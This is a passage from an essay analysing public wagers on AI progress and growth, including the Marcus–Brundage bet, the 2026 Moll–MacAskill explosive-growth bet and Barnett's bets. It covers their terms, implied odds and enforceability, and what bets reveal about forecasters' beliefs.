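The judges have to decide whether each task is technically feasible by the end of 2027 with modest resources, which Marcus and Brundage put at roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A task can count even if nobody has done it. This avoids the weakness in Barnett's milestones, which didn't count until somebody ran a test and published the result, and it helps Brundage with tasks that no company would attempt for profit.

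But somebody would have to pay for a real test. Ten attempts at the limit would cost $10 million and take about two years of one person's working time, to settle a bet worth $22,000. The panel will probably have to estimate what AI could do from whatever public evidence exists. That may be manageable for legal briefs, but it is hard to see how a judge could call a Nobel-calibre discovery feasible without seeing one. Even the Nobel committees often wait decades before deciding which discoveries deserve the prize.

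Marcus and Brundage changed the mathematics task after publication. The original wording called for "arbitrary" proofs, and the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it with Davis, who had framed the challenge. A modern proof may rely on whole areas of mathematics that nobody has written in a form software can check, so an AI might have had to translate those areas before it could start on the proof. The amended test uses only proofs whose theorems and definitions are already in libraries of software-checkable mathematics, or can be traced back to those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages. Marcus and Brundage haven't announced the page limit.

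The amendment made each proof easier, but the AI still has to succeed on all 20 papers. If its chance of success on each paper is s, and the papers are independent, it passes with probability s^20. A 90% success rate per paper gives it a 12% chance of passing, and it needs 96.6% per paper for an even chance.

### A pledge to donate whoever wins

The two men also promised to donate their full sums whoever wins. If Brundage wins, he still gives away $20,000, but he picks the charity. Marcus and Brundage say they made the bet to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions, not to make money.

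Charities will therefore receive $22,000 either way, and the winner chooses which ones. How much that is worth depends on how far their tastes differ. Let w be the value to Brundage of a dollar that goes to Marcus's charity, compared with a dollar that goes to his own. Compared with both men simply donating to their own favourites, the bet then offers him:

a gain of (1 − w) × $2,000 if he wins, and a loss of (1 − w) × $20,000 if he loses

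If w is 0.8, he stands to gain the equivalent of $400 or lose the equivalent of $4,000. The ratio is still ten to one, so he needs to be 91% confident, but he loses a fifth as much if he is wrong. If he likes both charities equally, he loses nothing.

The pledge therefore removes most of the financial penalty that Tabarrok wanted bets to impose. Marcus and Brundage are mainly risking their reputations, and there is no reason to think they are risking them in a ratio of ten to one. Brundage has put his name to an extremely confident forecast, and people will remember it if he is wrong. He may also have agreed to long odds partly because they showed his confidence at little extra cost. In that case, the 91% probability implied by the odds is only a rough guide to what he believed.

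Because the stakes go to charity, neither man can profit from the other's loss, and readers can hardly accuse either of betting out of greed. But the loser could still fail to pay, because Marcus and Brundage, unlike bettors on Long Bets, haven't handed over their money in advance.

### Marcus's count in late 2026

In September 2026, with sixteen months left, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved still looked like "approximately zero". If so, Brundage is likely to lose. But Marcus is a party to the bet, and he mentioned the figure in passing while criticising Musk, without going through the tasks. He also counted what AI had already solved, whereas the panel must judge what it could do with $1 million and ten weeks of preparation.

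Marcus's main objection is that AI still makes things up, which bears directly on the obituaries, legal briefs and film summary. The standard is stricter for briefs, which fail if they contain any invented case, than for obituaries, where only "obvious" hallucinations are ruled out. A developer could reasonably spend part of the ten weeks building a system that looks up every case it cites, which is much easier than stopping a chatbot from ever inventing anything.

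In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 99% chance that AI would read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, which is similar to the novel task in the bet. An older comment on Astral Codex Ten was less optimistic about fiction. Its writer found AI bad at noticing which further facts a situation called for, and suspected that it would also miss why characters in a drama act as they do. Neither is strong evidence about whether current systems pass. The result of the video-game task depends heavily on what the judges think "almost any" game means.

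The evidence on code is mixed. In early 2026 a programmer commenting on Astral Codex Ten gave Anthropic's Claude Code a bug that had taken him 21 minutes to trace, and it found the cause in 10. In a separate discussion on the same site, another programmer said that he and his colleagues spent about a third of their working time reviewing code, even though AI was helping the junior developers take on bigger projects. The bet requires code with no bugs at all. A system that made random mistakes at an average rate of one per 10,000 lines would have only a 37% chance of writing a 10,000-line program without any. To succeed nine times out of ten, it would have to make fewer than one mistake per 95,000 lines or so. Few human programmers could meet that standard, so the outcome depends heavily on how literally the panel reads "bug-free".

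The mathematics task looks promising for Brundage. Forecasters on a related Metaculus question gave AI a 90% chance of converting arbitrary proofs before 2030. That task is harder than the amended one, but it allows two more years. The olympiad results don't settle the matter, because the winning systems wrote their own proofs in ordinary language instead of translating other people's.

The remaining three tasks decide the bet. Marcus still gives Pulitzer-worthy novels as an example of what only the smartest people can do. The best evidence for Brundage concerns science. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #191*, a weekly newsletter from October 2026, that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude, the company's model, to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027. He thought it crazy that the share was so low, because he considers such a discovery clearly more likely than not.

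The 58% is the share of employees who expect the discovery, not the probability that it will happen, which Zvi stops short of putting above 95%. The employees know more than outsiders about their own systems, but they also have an interest in thinking well of them. Even if they are right, a scientist who directs Claude's work could bring the discovery to Nobel level but disqualify it from the bet, which allows little or no human involvement.

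Metaculus forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning in January 2025, when the bet was weeks old. That figure is now too old to be a good guide to his chances. Marcus and Brundage do not appear to have named their judges, and until they do, nobody can forecast how the panel will rule on words such as "calibre" and "reliably".

### Why Musk's silence is weak evidence

Wadhwa and Marcus gave Musk a choice. If he believed his forecast, he should take the bet, and if he wouldn't take it, he should admit that his pronouncements were off-the-cuff hunches. This assumes that only insincerity could keep him from betting. A fuller account of his reasons would be

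value of accepting = (A + B) × (p − q) + effect on reputation − time and trouble

The first term is the expected gain from the money, and it is the only one that depends directly on what Musk believes. It is tiny for him, since $500,000 to someone with $200 billion is like 25 cents to someone with $100,000, and $10 million is like $5. Wadhwa and Marcus conceded that half a million dollars was "chump change" to him, but said the point was to make public figures stand by their claims. That argument is about what he ought to do, so it doesn't help anyone infer his beliefs from what he did.

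Musk might well ignore Marcus's offers whether or not he believes his own predictions, because a bet could hurt his reputation more than help it. Marcus would gain attention from betting with one of the most famous people in the world, but Musk already has all the attention he wants, and his August 2026 prediction had about 1.5 million views within days. Winning would bring him little, and losing would give his critics a headline.

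Suppose a celebrity who believes his own forecasts would ignore 95 out of 100 such challenges, and one who doesn't would ignore all 100. Silence would then multiply the odds that a celebrity is insincere by 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, which is less than a tenth of a bit of evidence on the scale Christiano used for the olympiad bet.

Musk's past forecasts are better evidence of his reliability than his failure to answer Marcus's offers. He forecast that AI would be smarter than every human by the end of 2025, which Marcus says did not happen. The self-driving taxis he promised hadn't appeared by the time of the first challenge. Marcus adds that Musk always errs in the direction that raises his companies' share prices. Optimistic errors can be sincere, but a record of missed dates gives readers a reason to discount his next forecast whether or not he takes bets.

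An offer that nobody is likely to accept also reveals less about the challenger. If Marcus thought there was a 1% chance that Musk would accept, offering $1 million cost him $10,000 on average even if he was sure to lose the bet, and he got a good deal of publicity in return. He put up $2,000 in his bet with Brundage, who did accept.

Unequal wealth can also stop the poorer party from accepting a bet, even if they are sincere. Saar, a rich investor and poker player, offers to bet $100,000 on the conclusions of his organisation, Rootclaim. Scene Wiki's *Rootclaim*, an index to Alexander's blog, quotes Alexander as tempted, "except $100,000 is too much money". Readers once urged Alexander to bet against Saar on whether vitamin D helps against COVID. According to Scene Wiki's *Peter Miller*, the two had a good discussion but couldn't agree on terms.

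### Freddie deBoer's offer to Scott Alexander

In February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not seriously disrupt the American economy within three years. He was tired of commentators who predicted that AI would soon change everything. *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* asked people to show what AI was doing now instead of telling him what it would do.

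Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists 17 conditions, all of which must hold on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win. They include unemployment of no more than 18%, real GDP between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level, and less than 35% of income going to the top 1%. DeBoer chose economic measures because he considers them "more-or-less objective and measurable" (quoted in Kling's *AI and the Economy*), while terms such as AGI let people change the criteria later.

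Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes Alexander's counter-offer: "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game." He said his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that such large economic effects might take a few years more.

TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer, reports that he called this a motte-and-bailey, meaning that someone makes an extravagant claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged. He was particularly annoyed by a claim that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years. But by the same account, that claim came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so Alexander was being asked to bet on someone else's forecast.

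Alexander was right to refuse, given his own forecast. An estimate on Astral Codex Ten, apparently his, gives a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. Someone who believes that and expects the economy to take years to react should expect to lose an even-money bet on economic upheaval by early 2029. In February 2026, traders on Manifold gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning. At those odds, and with equal stakes, Alexander would have lost $1,100 on average by accepting.

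The terms were also poor, partly because most of the limits were so wide that the economy could change enormously without crossing them. DeBoer would still win if GDP grew by more than 10% a year for three years. One Manifold trader refused to bet because growth just short of the limit would support Alexander's view of AI but count as a win for deBoer.

But deBoer needed all 17 conditions to hold. If they were independent and each had a 97% chance of holding, the chance of all 17 holding would be only 60%. The weakest condition was that no occupational category would lose half its jobs. On Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, which priced the conditions separately, this one had a 71% chance. In *zeshen's shortform*, zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except this one, because some categories are very small. Traders asked whether deBoer meant the broad groups used by the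 Bureau of Labor Statistics or narrow ones such as interpreters and translators. Another reader suggested counting only categories with at least a million jobs, which would have fixed most of the problem.

Alexander's counter-offer of a bet for 2036 also had a flaw. It couldn't use the same numbers, because ordinary growth over ten years could exceed them. If GDP grew by just over 3% a year, it would rise by 35% in that time and deBoer would lose. Productivity growth of about 1.8% a year would be enough to break his ten-year cap of 20%. The two men would have had to recalculate most of the limits, and there is no sign that they tried.

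DeBoer evidently didn't accept the 2036 bet either. If turning down an offer proved insincerity, both he and Alexander would be insincere. A simpler reading is that both meant what they said and disagreed mainly about the 2030s, which the original bet would not have covered.

### Annan, Lindzen and the price of a bet

A failed negotiation can be more informative than an unanswered offer if the parties state the odds they would accept. In November 2004 *Reason* magazine reported that Richard Lindzen, a climate scientist who doubted forecasts of dangerous warming, was willing to bet that global temperatures would be lower in twenty years. James Annan, who works on climate prediction, contacted him to arrange a bet.

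Lindzen and Annan exchanged proposals but never agreed on terms. Under the last proposal, Lindzen would win if the temperature changed by less than 0.2°C, Annan would win if it rose by 0.4°C or more, and anything in between would cancel the bet. Lindzen wanted odds of 20 to 1, presumably with Annan risking $20 for every $1 Lindzen risked.

At those odds, Lindzen needed only a 4.8% chance of winning to break even, leaving aside the cases where nobody would pay. He would also have won if temperatures rose slightly, whereas he had reportedly been willing to bet on cooling. Someone who thought cooling was more likely than not would have expected to make money on these terms even at equal stakes. His demand therefore suggests that he was much less sure of cooling than the magazine's report implied.

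It doesn't show that he thought his chance was close to 4.8%. He may have been bargaining, or he may have wanted a large reward for years of waiting and publicity. But he named the odds he wanted, and readers can compare them with his earlier claim. They can't do the same for Musk, because Marcus has never got him to say what odds he would accept.

Accepting a bet doesn't prove sincerity either. In 2005 two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, bet Annan $10,000 on the climate. They lost in 2017 and didn't pay him.

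## The 2026 bet on explosive economic growth

In August 2026 five people staked $300,000 between them with no more security than Annan had against the Russian physicists.

The macroeconomist Benjamin Moll proposed the bet on X on 14 August, and the parties agreed on terms over the next two days. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The fast-growth side wins if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per capita (output per person, adjusted for inflation) rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. Tom Cohen, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie, and the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, together staked $60,000 on that side. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against them, so the implied probability of explosive growth is 20%.

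### A disagreement about economics

Three weeks after the bet, Moll and Imas (2026) wrote in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in AI capabilities was already happening, but that they expected the economic effects to come with long and variable lags. They think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline.

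They were responding to much bolder forecasts. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested growth of 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, thought 30% or more was possible within a decade. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas told people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

The bet tests only the upper part of this range. If output per person grew by 14% a year for seven years, Americans would be two and a half times as rich and Moll would still win. So a win for Moll wouldn't show that his baseline was right, let alone that AI had progressed slowly.

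Even Anthropic's most dramatic published scenario falls close to the line. In that scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work and US GDP grows by 15% a year, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*. But the bet is about output per person. If the population grew by 0.5%, GDP growth of exactly 15% would come to about 14.4% per person, and Moll would win. (The newspaper also gives a doubling time of four and a half years, which would require growth of nearly 17% and would be enough for MacAskill.)

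Despite the bet's title, MacAskill's side can win even if AI doesn't cause the growth. The American economy last grew this fast when it mobilised for the Second World War, and another mobilisation on that scale could win them the bet.

### A worked example

For any quarter Q, the previous peak is the highest quarterly figure up to and including the quarter one year earlier. The fast-growth side wins if

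output per person in Q ≥ 1.15 × previous peak

Suppose output per person stands at 100 in the last quarter of 2029, a record. A severe recession then cuts it to 84 by the second quarter of 2030, after which it recovers and a real boom follows. The figures are invented:

| Quarter | Output per person | A year earlier | Growth over the year | Previous peak | Growth over the peak | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
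| 2031 Q2 | 98 | 84 | 16.7% | 100 | −2.0% | does not count |
| 2032 Q2 | 111 | 98 | 13.3% | 100 | 11.0% | does not count |
| 2032 Q3 | 116 | 101 | 14.9% | 101 | 14.9% | close call |
| 2032 Q4 | 122 | 104 | 17.3% | 104 | 17.3% | fast-growth side wins |

The previous-peak rule would exclude a rebound in which the economy grew by more than 15% in the year to the second quarter of 2031 but people were still poorer than before the recession. Something similar happened after the Covid lockdowns, when US output rose by about 12% in the year to the second quarter of 2021 but was only slightly above its pre-pandemic level.

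The rule can only make winning harder for MacAskill's side. The figure from a year earlier can't be higher than the previous peak, so any quarter that qualifies has also grown by at least 15% over the year. After a slump, the economy would have to grow faster than that to qualify. If it were 10% below its peak, it would need to grow by 28% in a year. This would matter if AI badly disrupted the economy before speeding up growth.

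### The disputes each clause prevents

| Clause | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|
| Named series: real GDP per capita from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles the US national accounts | whether to use some other measure of output or inflation |
| Previous peak | whether recovery from a recession counts as explosive growth |
| Humans only | whether AI systems belong in the population figure |
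| Immediate settlement | whether a later crash cancels a win, and whether the winners must wait until 2034 |
| Third estimate for close calls | whether to trust an early figure that might change within weeks |
| No reopening after revisions | whether the winner owes a refund when the BEA updates old figures |
| Inflation adjustment | whether the loser can pay in dollars that buy less |

Moll posted the previous-peak rule on 15 August, and MacAskill posted the humans-only rule later. The list of posts attached to the terms doesn't give their reasons, but each man seems to have been guarding against a way he could lose the bet. Moll could have lost because of an ordinary recovery, and MacAskill could have lost despite a boom if official population figures began to include AI systems. For example, if output rose by 20% and counting AI systems raised the population figure by 10%, measured output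 per person would rise by only 9%. Under the terms, the parties would ignore the AI systems and divide output by the number of people.

MacAskill proposed a set of terms on 14 August, before either rule appeared, and Moll posted the final agreement on 15 August. The list doesn't show which side proposed the remaining clauses.

Even when a bet names a data series, that series may not measure what the parties disagree about. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell argues that real GDP is a reasonable guide to prosperity when comparing countries or decades, but a poor one when comparing different ways that technology might develop. He thinks people would often be better off in a future where GDP grew more slowly. If he is right, AI could transform American life without producing the required 15%. Caplan and Karnofsky allowed for a related problem in their own growth bet. Caplan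 explains that their terms can count goods that AI systems make for their own purposes, even if no country includes those goods in its statistics. Moll and MacAskill instead chose a figure that anyone can look up, which left them without that flexibility.

### Revisions and the missing arbiter

The BEA publishes three estimates for each quarter, roughly a month apart, and revises them again in later years. If a release shows growth of between 14.5% and 15.5% over the peak, the parties use the third estimate for that quarter. In the example above, they would wait for the third estimate if the first were 14.9%. MacAskill's side would win if the third estimate were 15.1%, and the bet would continue if it were still 14.9%.

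The rule against reopening applies only once the bet has settled. Until then, any BEA release can produce a win, including one that revises an old quarter. If the agency first put growth for some quarter of 2030 at 14.2% and raised it to 15.8% two years later, the terms, read literally, would give MacAskill's side the win. A revision to 15.3% would fall in the close-call range, and the parties would have to go back to the original third estimate, which might well be too low for a win. A downward revision could never help Moll recover a bet he had already lost. The fast-growth side therefore gets several chances with each quarter, though the parties may not have intended this.

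For the last quarter of 2033, Moll's side has the advantage instead. If the first estimate shows growth of 14.4%, it wins immediately, even if the third estimate is later 15.2%.

The terms leave anything the rules don't cover, such as the BEA abandoning the series, to a neutral third party, who will be chosen only if a dispute arises. By then each side will know which ruling it needs and will probably judge candidates accordingly. The terms include no method for choosing an arbiter if the two sides can't agree. Caplan avoided this problem in the Karnofsky bet by naming three backup adjudicators in order of priority, starting with Alex Tabarrok. Moll and MacAskill could still do the same, and it would be easiest now, before either knows which ruling would help them.

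The payment rules have a smaller gap of the same kind. All sums rise with the US consumer price index from August 2026, but the terms don't specify what happens if that index disappears. Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan has a fallback for that case.

### Three debts of honour

The $240,000 is really three separate bets, each at four to one:

| Fast-growth bettor | Stake | Opponent | Opponent's stake |
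|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

Each loser pays their own opponent directly, so Moll wouldn't have to cover for Ho if Ho failed to pay. But Ho is responsible for five-sixths of the money on his side, and Albanie and Cohen both depend on him to pay if they win.

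Everyone receives cash except MacAskill. If he wins, Moll sends the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival. Under the terms, Moll directs the money to "a charity he chooses", and it is slightly unclear whether "he" means Moll or MacAskill.

Nobody has put money in escrow, and the terms describe the bet as an "honor commitment backed by reputation". One advantage of this is that everyone can keep their money invested until early 2034.

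Leaving conscience aside, a loser who owes a sum L does better to pay if

L < s × R

where s is the chance that people would notice a default and R is what the loser's good name is worth to them at that point. If a default had a 90% chance of becoming known, Moll would gain by paying $40,000 as long as his reputation was worth more than about $44,000 to him. That is surely true of a well-known economist today. MacAskill would need to value his at only about $11,000. For Ho, who could owe $200,000, the figure is about $222,000, so honour is the weakest security where the debt is largest.

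The bettors used their real names, linked to their own websites and published the terms, so refusing to pay could damage a loser's reputation. An unpaid winner would have good reason to complain publicly. Settlement depends on official figures, so a loser would find it hard to claim that they owed nothing.

R is harder to be sure about because it depends on the bettor's situation when the debt falls due. Someone who had retired, changed careers or lost their good name in an unrelated scandal might have little left to protect. A willing bettor could also be unable to pay. That risk is probably smaller for Moll and Ho than it first appears, since they would owe money only after the economy had boomed.

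Ho may have a natural hedge for this bet. *I'm just stuck* (Roytburg, 2026) profiles a former OpenAI researcher of the same name, who doubts that AI will soon improve itself and thinks the leading AI companies are overvalued. He had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares that he couldn't yet sell, which he called a huge proportion of his net worth. If he is the bettor, explosive growth would probably make the shares worth much more, just when he needed the money to pay Albanie and Cohen. If AI disappointed, he would lose on the shares but win $50,000 from the bet. The hedge lasts only as long as he holds the shares, and he had just advised his former colleagues to sell theirs if they could.

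Moll and MacAskill's terms don't cover the death of either bettor, which is a real omission in a bet that can last more than seven years. Barnett and Caplan, by contrast, agreed to call off their growth bet if either died, and Colbourn bound his heirs to repay Grilo. An executor generally has to pay the debts that a court would enforce before distributing what is left, and may have no right to pay a debt of honour unless the heirs agree. The winner could therefore go unpaid even if the dead bettor had intended to pay.

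### What the courts would do

In the United States, state law mostly governs whether bets can be enforced, and courts in most states won't enforce a private wager. New York's law voids contracts that stake money on any "unknown or contingent event", which seems to cover a bet on next year's GDP. Some states also let losers sue to recover money they have paid.

English law used to be similar. The Gaming Act 1845 made wagers void, but the Gambling Act 2005 reversed this for bets made from September 2007, so a court can now enforce a bet, but only if the parties meant it to be legally binding. In 1938 an English court rejected a man's claim to winnings from a football pool because the rules made the arrangement binding in honour only. A judge might read "honor commitment" the same way, though a winner could argue that it only explains why there is no escrow. The terms don't specify which country's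 law applies. MacAskill and the others should therefore assume that they can't sue.

The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace learned how badly a public bet can go. In 1870 he accepted a challenge from John Hampden, who believed the Earth was flat, to prove that the surface of standing water curves. Each man deposited £500 with John Henry Walsh, the editor of a sporting magazine, who also acted as referee. Wallace set up two markers at equal heights along the Old Bedford River, a long straight canal, and viewed them through a telescope. They would have lined up on a flat Earth, but the nearer one looked higher, so Walsh awarded Wallace the money.

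Hampden refused to accept the result and demanded his deposit back, but Walsh paid Wallace anyway. Hampden then spent years threatening Wallace and publicly accusing him of fraud. Wallace won libel cases against him, and Hampden went to prison, but Wallace had trouble collecting damages. In 1876 a court ruled the wager void and said Walsh should have returned Hampden's £500 when he asked for it. Wallace later reckoned that the affair had cost him considerably more than he won.

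Wallace had a clear question, an independent referee and a third party holding both stakes, which is more protection than Moll and MacAskill have. But the escrow was worthless, because the law let the loser withdraw his money until the holder paid it out. Concern for his reputation didn't hold Hampden to the bet either, because the people whose respect he wanted thought the Earth was flat and admired him for refusing to give in. The 2026 bettors are better placed, because both sides seem to want the respect of many of the same economists and AI researchers. The main risk is that one of them leaves that circle.

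### What the 20% means in a richer world

The fast-growth side gets paid only if the country has become much richer, when an extra dollar may be worth less to them. If v is again the value of a dollar in that world compared with a dollar in a world without explosive growth, the bet breaks even at

probability = 1 / (1 + 4v)

This gives the familiar 20% when v is 1, 33% when v is one half, and 56% when v is one fifth. MacAskill's side may therefore need to be much more confident than the odds imply.

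The same applies to Moll in reverse, because he would lose his $40,000 when he could best afford to. If v were one half for him, the bet would still be slightly favorable even if he thought explosive growth had a 30% chance. Economists call a figure like the 20% a risk-neutral probability. Chow and colleagues explain that it weights each future by how likely it is and how much an extra dollar would be worth in it. Anyone who reads the 20% as the point between the two sides' beliefs is assuming that money is worth the same whether or not explosive growth happens.

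Suppose a dollar's value is inversely proportional to income, and output per person grows by 2% in an ordinary year but by 15% in the year that wins the bet. Incomes at the end of that year would be about 13% higher than without the boom, so v would be 0.89 and the break-even probability would rise only slightly, to 22%. Immediate settlement helps keep v high because the winners are paid at the start of the boom instead of years into it.

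But this calculation probably makes v too high. A person who has just seen 15% growth may expect more, and could already feel much richer. Anyone who owns shares in AI companies might actually be much richer. For MacAskill, v depends on what a donation to AI safety could still achieve at that point, which readers of Grilo's offer also disagreed about. The inflation adjustment can't solve this problem, because it preserves how much the money can buy but not how much good an additional purchase would do.

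### Barnett's growth bets with Sanders and Caplan

Matthew Barnett had tried a different solution in 2023, when he made two smaller bets on explosive growth. The first was with Ted Sanders, who saw very little chance that AGI would greatly speed up growth by 2043. He made the second with Caplan while their bet on Caplan's exams was still open.

| | Moll, MacAskill and others | Barnett and Sanders | Barnett and Caplan |
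|---|---|---|---|
| What must grow | US real GDP per capita | gross world product or world energy use | gross world product |
| Threshold | 15% above previous peak | 30% above previous yearly peak | 30% above previous yearly peak |
| Deadline | end of 2033 | 1 January 2043 | 1 January 2043 |
| Stake on fast growth | $60,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Stake against | $240,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Stakes rise with | consumer prices | a fund that tracks the S&P 500 | the S&P 500 |

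All three bets have four-to-one odds, but the implied 20% probability refers to very different events. Barnett needs twice the growth rate across the whole world, but has nine more years to get it. Sanders also gave him better terms than Caplan did, since a surge in energy use would be enough for him to win even if the GDP figures didn't reflect the change.

Barnett and Caplan tied the payout to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, because, as Caplan put it, "$2,000 nominal will be a trivial sum in 2043" if Barnett is right. Adjusting the payout for consumer prices would also have protected Barnett from inflation. But share prices might rise far faster than consumer prices in a boom, so Barnett could win more than he would with that adjustment.

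Suppose shares rise tenfold by 2043 with explosive growth and threefold without it. Barnett would win $20,000 from Caplan or lose $1,500, which is about 13 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If a dollar is worth only 30% as much in the boom because everyone has so many more of them, the two effects cancel and his break-even probability is again 20%. Tying stakes to the stock market therefore makes the implied probability easier to interpret, as long as the value of money falls roughly in proportion to the rise in share prices. Moll and MacAskill's shorter deadline makes the problem less serious, but they could have used the same method.

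Barnett's case for fast growth is that developers can copy AI workers far more quickly than people can raise children, and that a growing population of AI workers would also invent better ones. Caplan thinks hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones, would slow growth. He asked how world output could "more than double in a year" when it takes a decade to collect the permits for a building.

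The bet requires output to exceed 130% of its previous peak, which is growth of 30%, far less than a doubling. Caplan may have read the figure as growth of 130%. If so, he accepted a considerably worse bet than he thought, and he and Barnett should clear this up long before 2043. The bottlenecks would still make 30% growth difficult, but they are a better argument against a doubling.

### Whether either side is bluffing

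Tabarrok, who had called a bet a tax on bullshit, didn't think anybody in the 2026 bet was bullshitting. He wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that the two sides had a genuine and important disagreement and that he would side with Moll.

The sums support him. If MacAskill privately gave explosive growth only a 5% chance, he would expect to lose $7,500 on his $10,000 stake, counting a dollar to his charity as equal to a dollar of his own. If Moll privately gave it a 40% chance, he would expect to lose $10,000. Either might pay that much for publicity, but that would be expensive for an academic. To bluff, Ho would have to risk five times as much money as Moll.

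The two sides could both be sincere without being far apart in their beliefs, but Moll calls even 10% growth extremely unlikely in a later essay, which suggests that his figure is well below 20%. Forecasters with no stake in the bet also tend to expect more ordinary growth. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Gad Levanon, for example, expects GDP to grow by 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession. If he is right, MacAskill's side will then have only two years left to win.

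## What bets show about the reliability of predictions

When Tabarrok wrote that nobody in the growth bet was bullshitting, he meant that the bettors believe roughly what they say. Readers usually also want to know whether a forecaster is well calibrated (for example, whether about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen) and whether they are right about the specific question being considered.

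A forecaster can have any of these qualities without the others. Remmelt was sincere about the AI crash and still lost. Brundage could be perfectly calibrated and still lose to Marcus, because a calibrated forecaster who gives events a 91% chance should be wrong about one time in eleven. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

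A single bet can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, and even twenty bets are a weak test. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 20 independent forecasts at 70%, between 10 and 18 of them will come true more than 97% of the time, so a success rate anywhere from 50% to 90% is consistent with good calibration. Barnett has made more public bets on AI than most people, and the only ones he has settled are those he conceded.

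### What an accepted bet reveals

If money were the only motive, the implied probability would put a firm limit on what each side believes. Other motives move the limit. Let R be the value in dollars of everything else the backer gets from the bet, such as publicity or the pleasure of making a point. With a stake of A against B and an implied probability q, all a reader can infer about the backer's belief p is that

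p > q − R / (A + B)

Alexander and Vitor staked $100 each on AI images. Leaving publicity aside, the bet was worth taking only if Alexander thought he had at least a 50% chance of winning. If he valued the publicity at $50, that minimum falls to 25%, and if he valued it at $100, the bet was worth taking whatever he believed. MacAskill's growth bet has combined stakes of $50,000, so $50 of publicity would lower his minimum by a tenth of a percentage point, and even $2,500 would only lower it from 20% to 15%. Large stakes therefore make a bet much better evidence of sincerity, at least for people who would notice the loss.

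Hedging and charity also make a bet's odds a weaker guide to what the bettor believes. Remmelt thought a crash was only 12.5% likely, but he could reasonably stay in a bet that implied 16.67% because he had a special use for money in a crash. Marcus and Brundage promised to donate their stakes whoever won, so neither would save much by betting cautiously.

### Why would two reasonable people bet?

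It is somewhat odd for two thoughtful people to bet against each other for profit, since each has just learned that the other expects to win. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, see different evidence, and update correctly, they can't go on disagreeing about the probability of an event once their new probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The two people don't have to show each other their evidence, because each can treat the other's probability as a summary of it.

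In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a similar result about trade. They assumed that people dislike risk, interpret evidence in the same way, and have already made every trade that suits their circumstances. New private information then gives such people no reason to trade with each other, provided that everyone's willingness to trade is common knowledge.

Suppose two economists both give an event a 30% chance. One is about to read an unpublished study that is equally likely to raise the chance to 60% or cut it to zero, and her colleague knows this. After reading it, she offers him an even-money bet that the event will happen. If he still believed 30%, he would gladly bet against it. But she would only make the offer if the study had raised her estimate to 60%, so he should raise his own to 60% and decline.

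People do bet, so at least one of these assumptions must fail. Remmelt's hedge doesn't contradict Milgrom and Stokey, because he had not already made every trade that suited him. Most AI bettors probably violate the assumption that both sides start with the same beliefs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. A bet between such people shows readers where they disagree, but neither has to know anything that the other doesn't.

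### The danger of being accepted

Someone who does know more is especially likely to accept an open offer. Economists call this adverse selection, and a bettor can put a number on it. Suppose Carla is 70% sure of a claim and offers even odds on it to all comers. If people are twice as likely to accept when she is wrong as when she is right, her chance of being right once somebody accepts is

0.7 / (0.7 + 2 × 0.3) ≈ 54%

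Her expected gain falls from 40 cents to about 8 cents per dollar staked, and she has learned only that someone is willing to bet against her.

Barnett took this risk when he offered the public a bet on test questions he had not read, and Christiano took it when he let Yudkowsky choose which of his forecasts to challenge. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment, difficulty of using bets in this way*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, lists adverse selection among several reasons why it is hard to read probabilities from bets. Another is that people hear about only some bets. If bettors mostly publicise the ones they are winning, the published bets will make them look like better forecasters than they are.

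Adverse selection can also explain why people refuse bets. When someone calls a thing certain, one reader of that post likes to offer a bet of his $10 against their $100, and he finds that most people are much less sure than they claimed. That is often true, but a confident offer from a stranger also gives them a new reason for doubt.

### Bet or update

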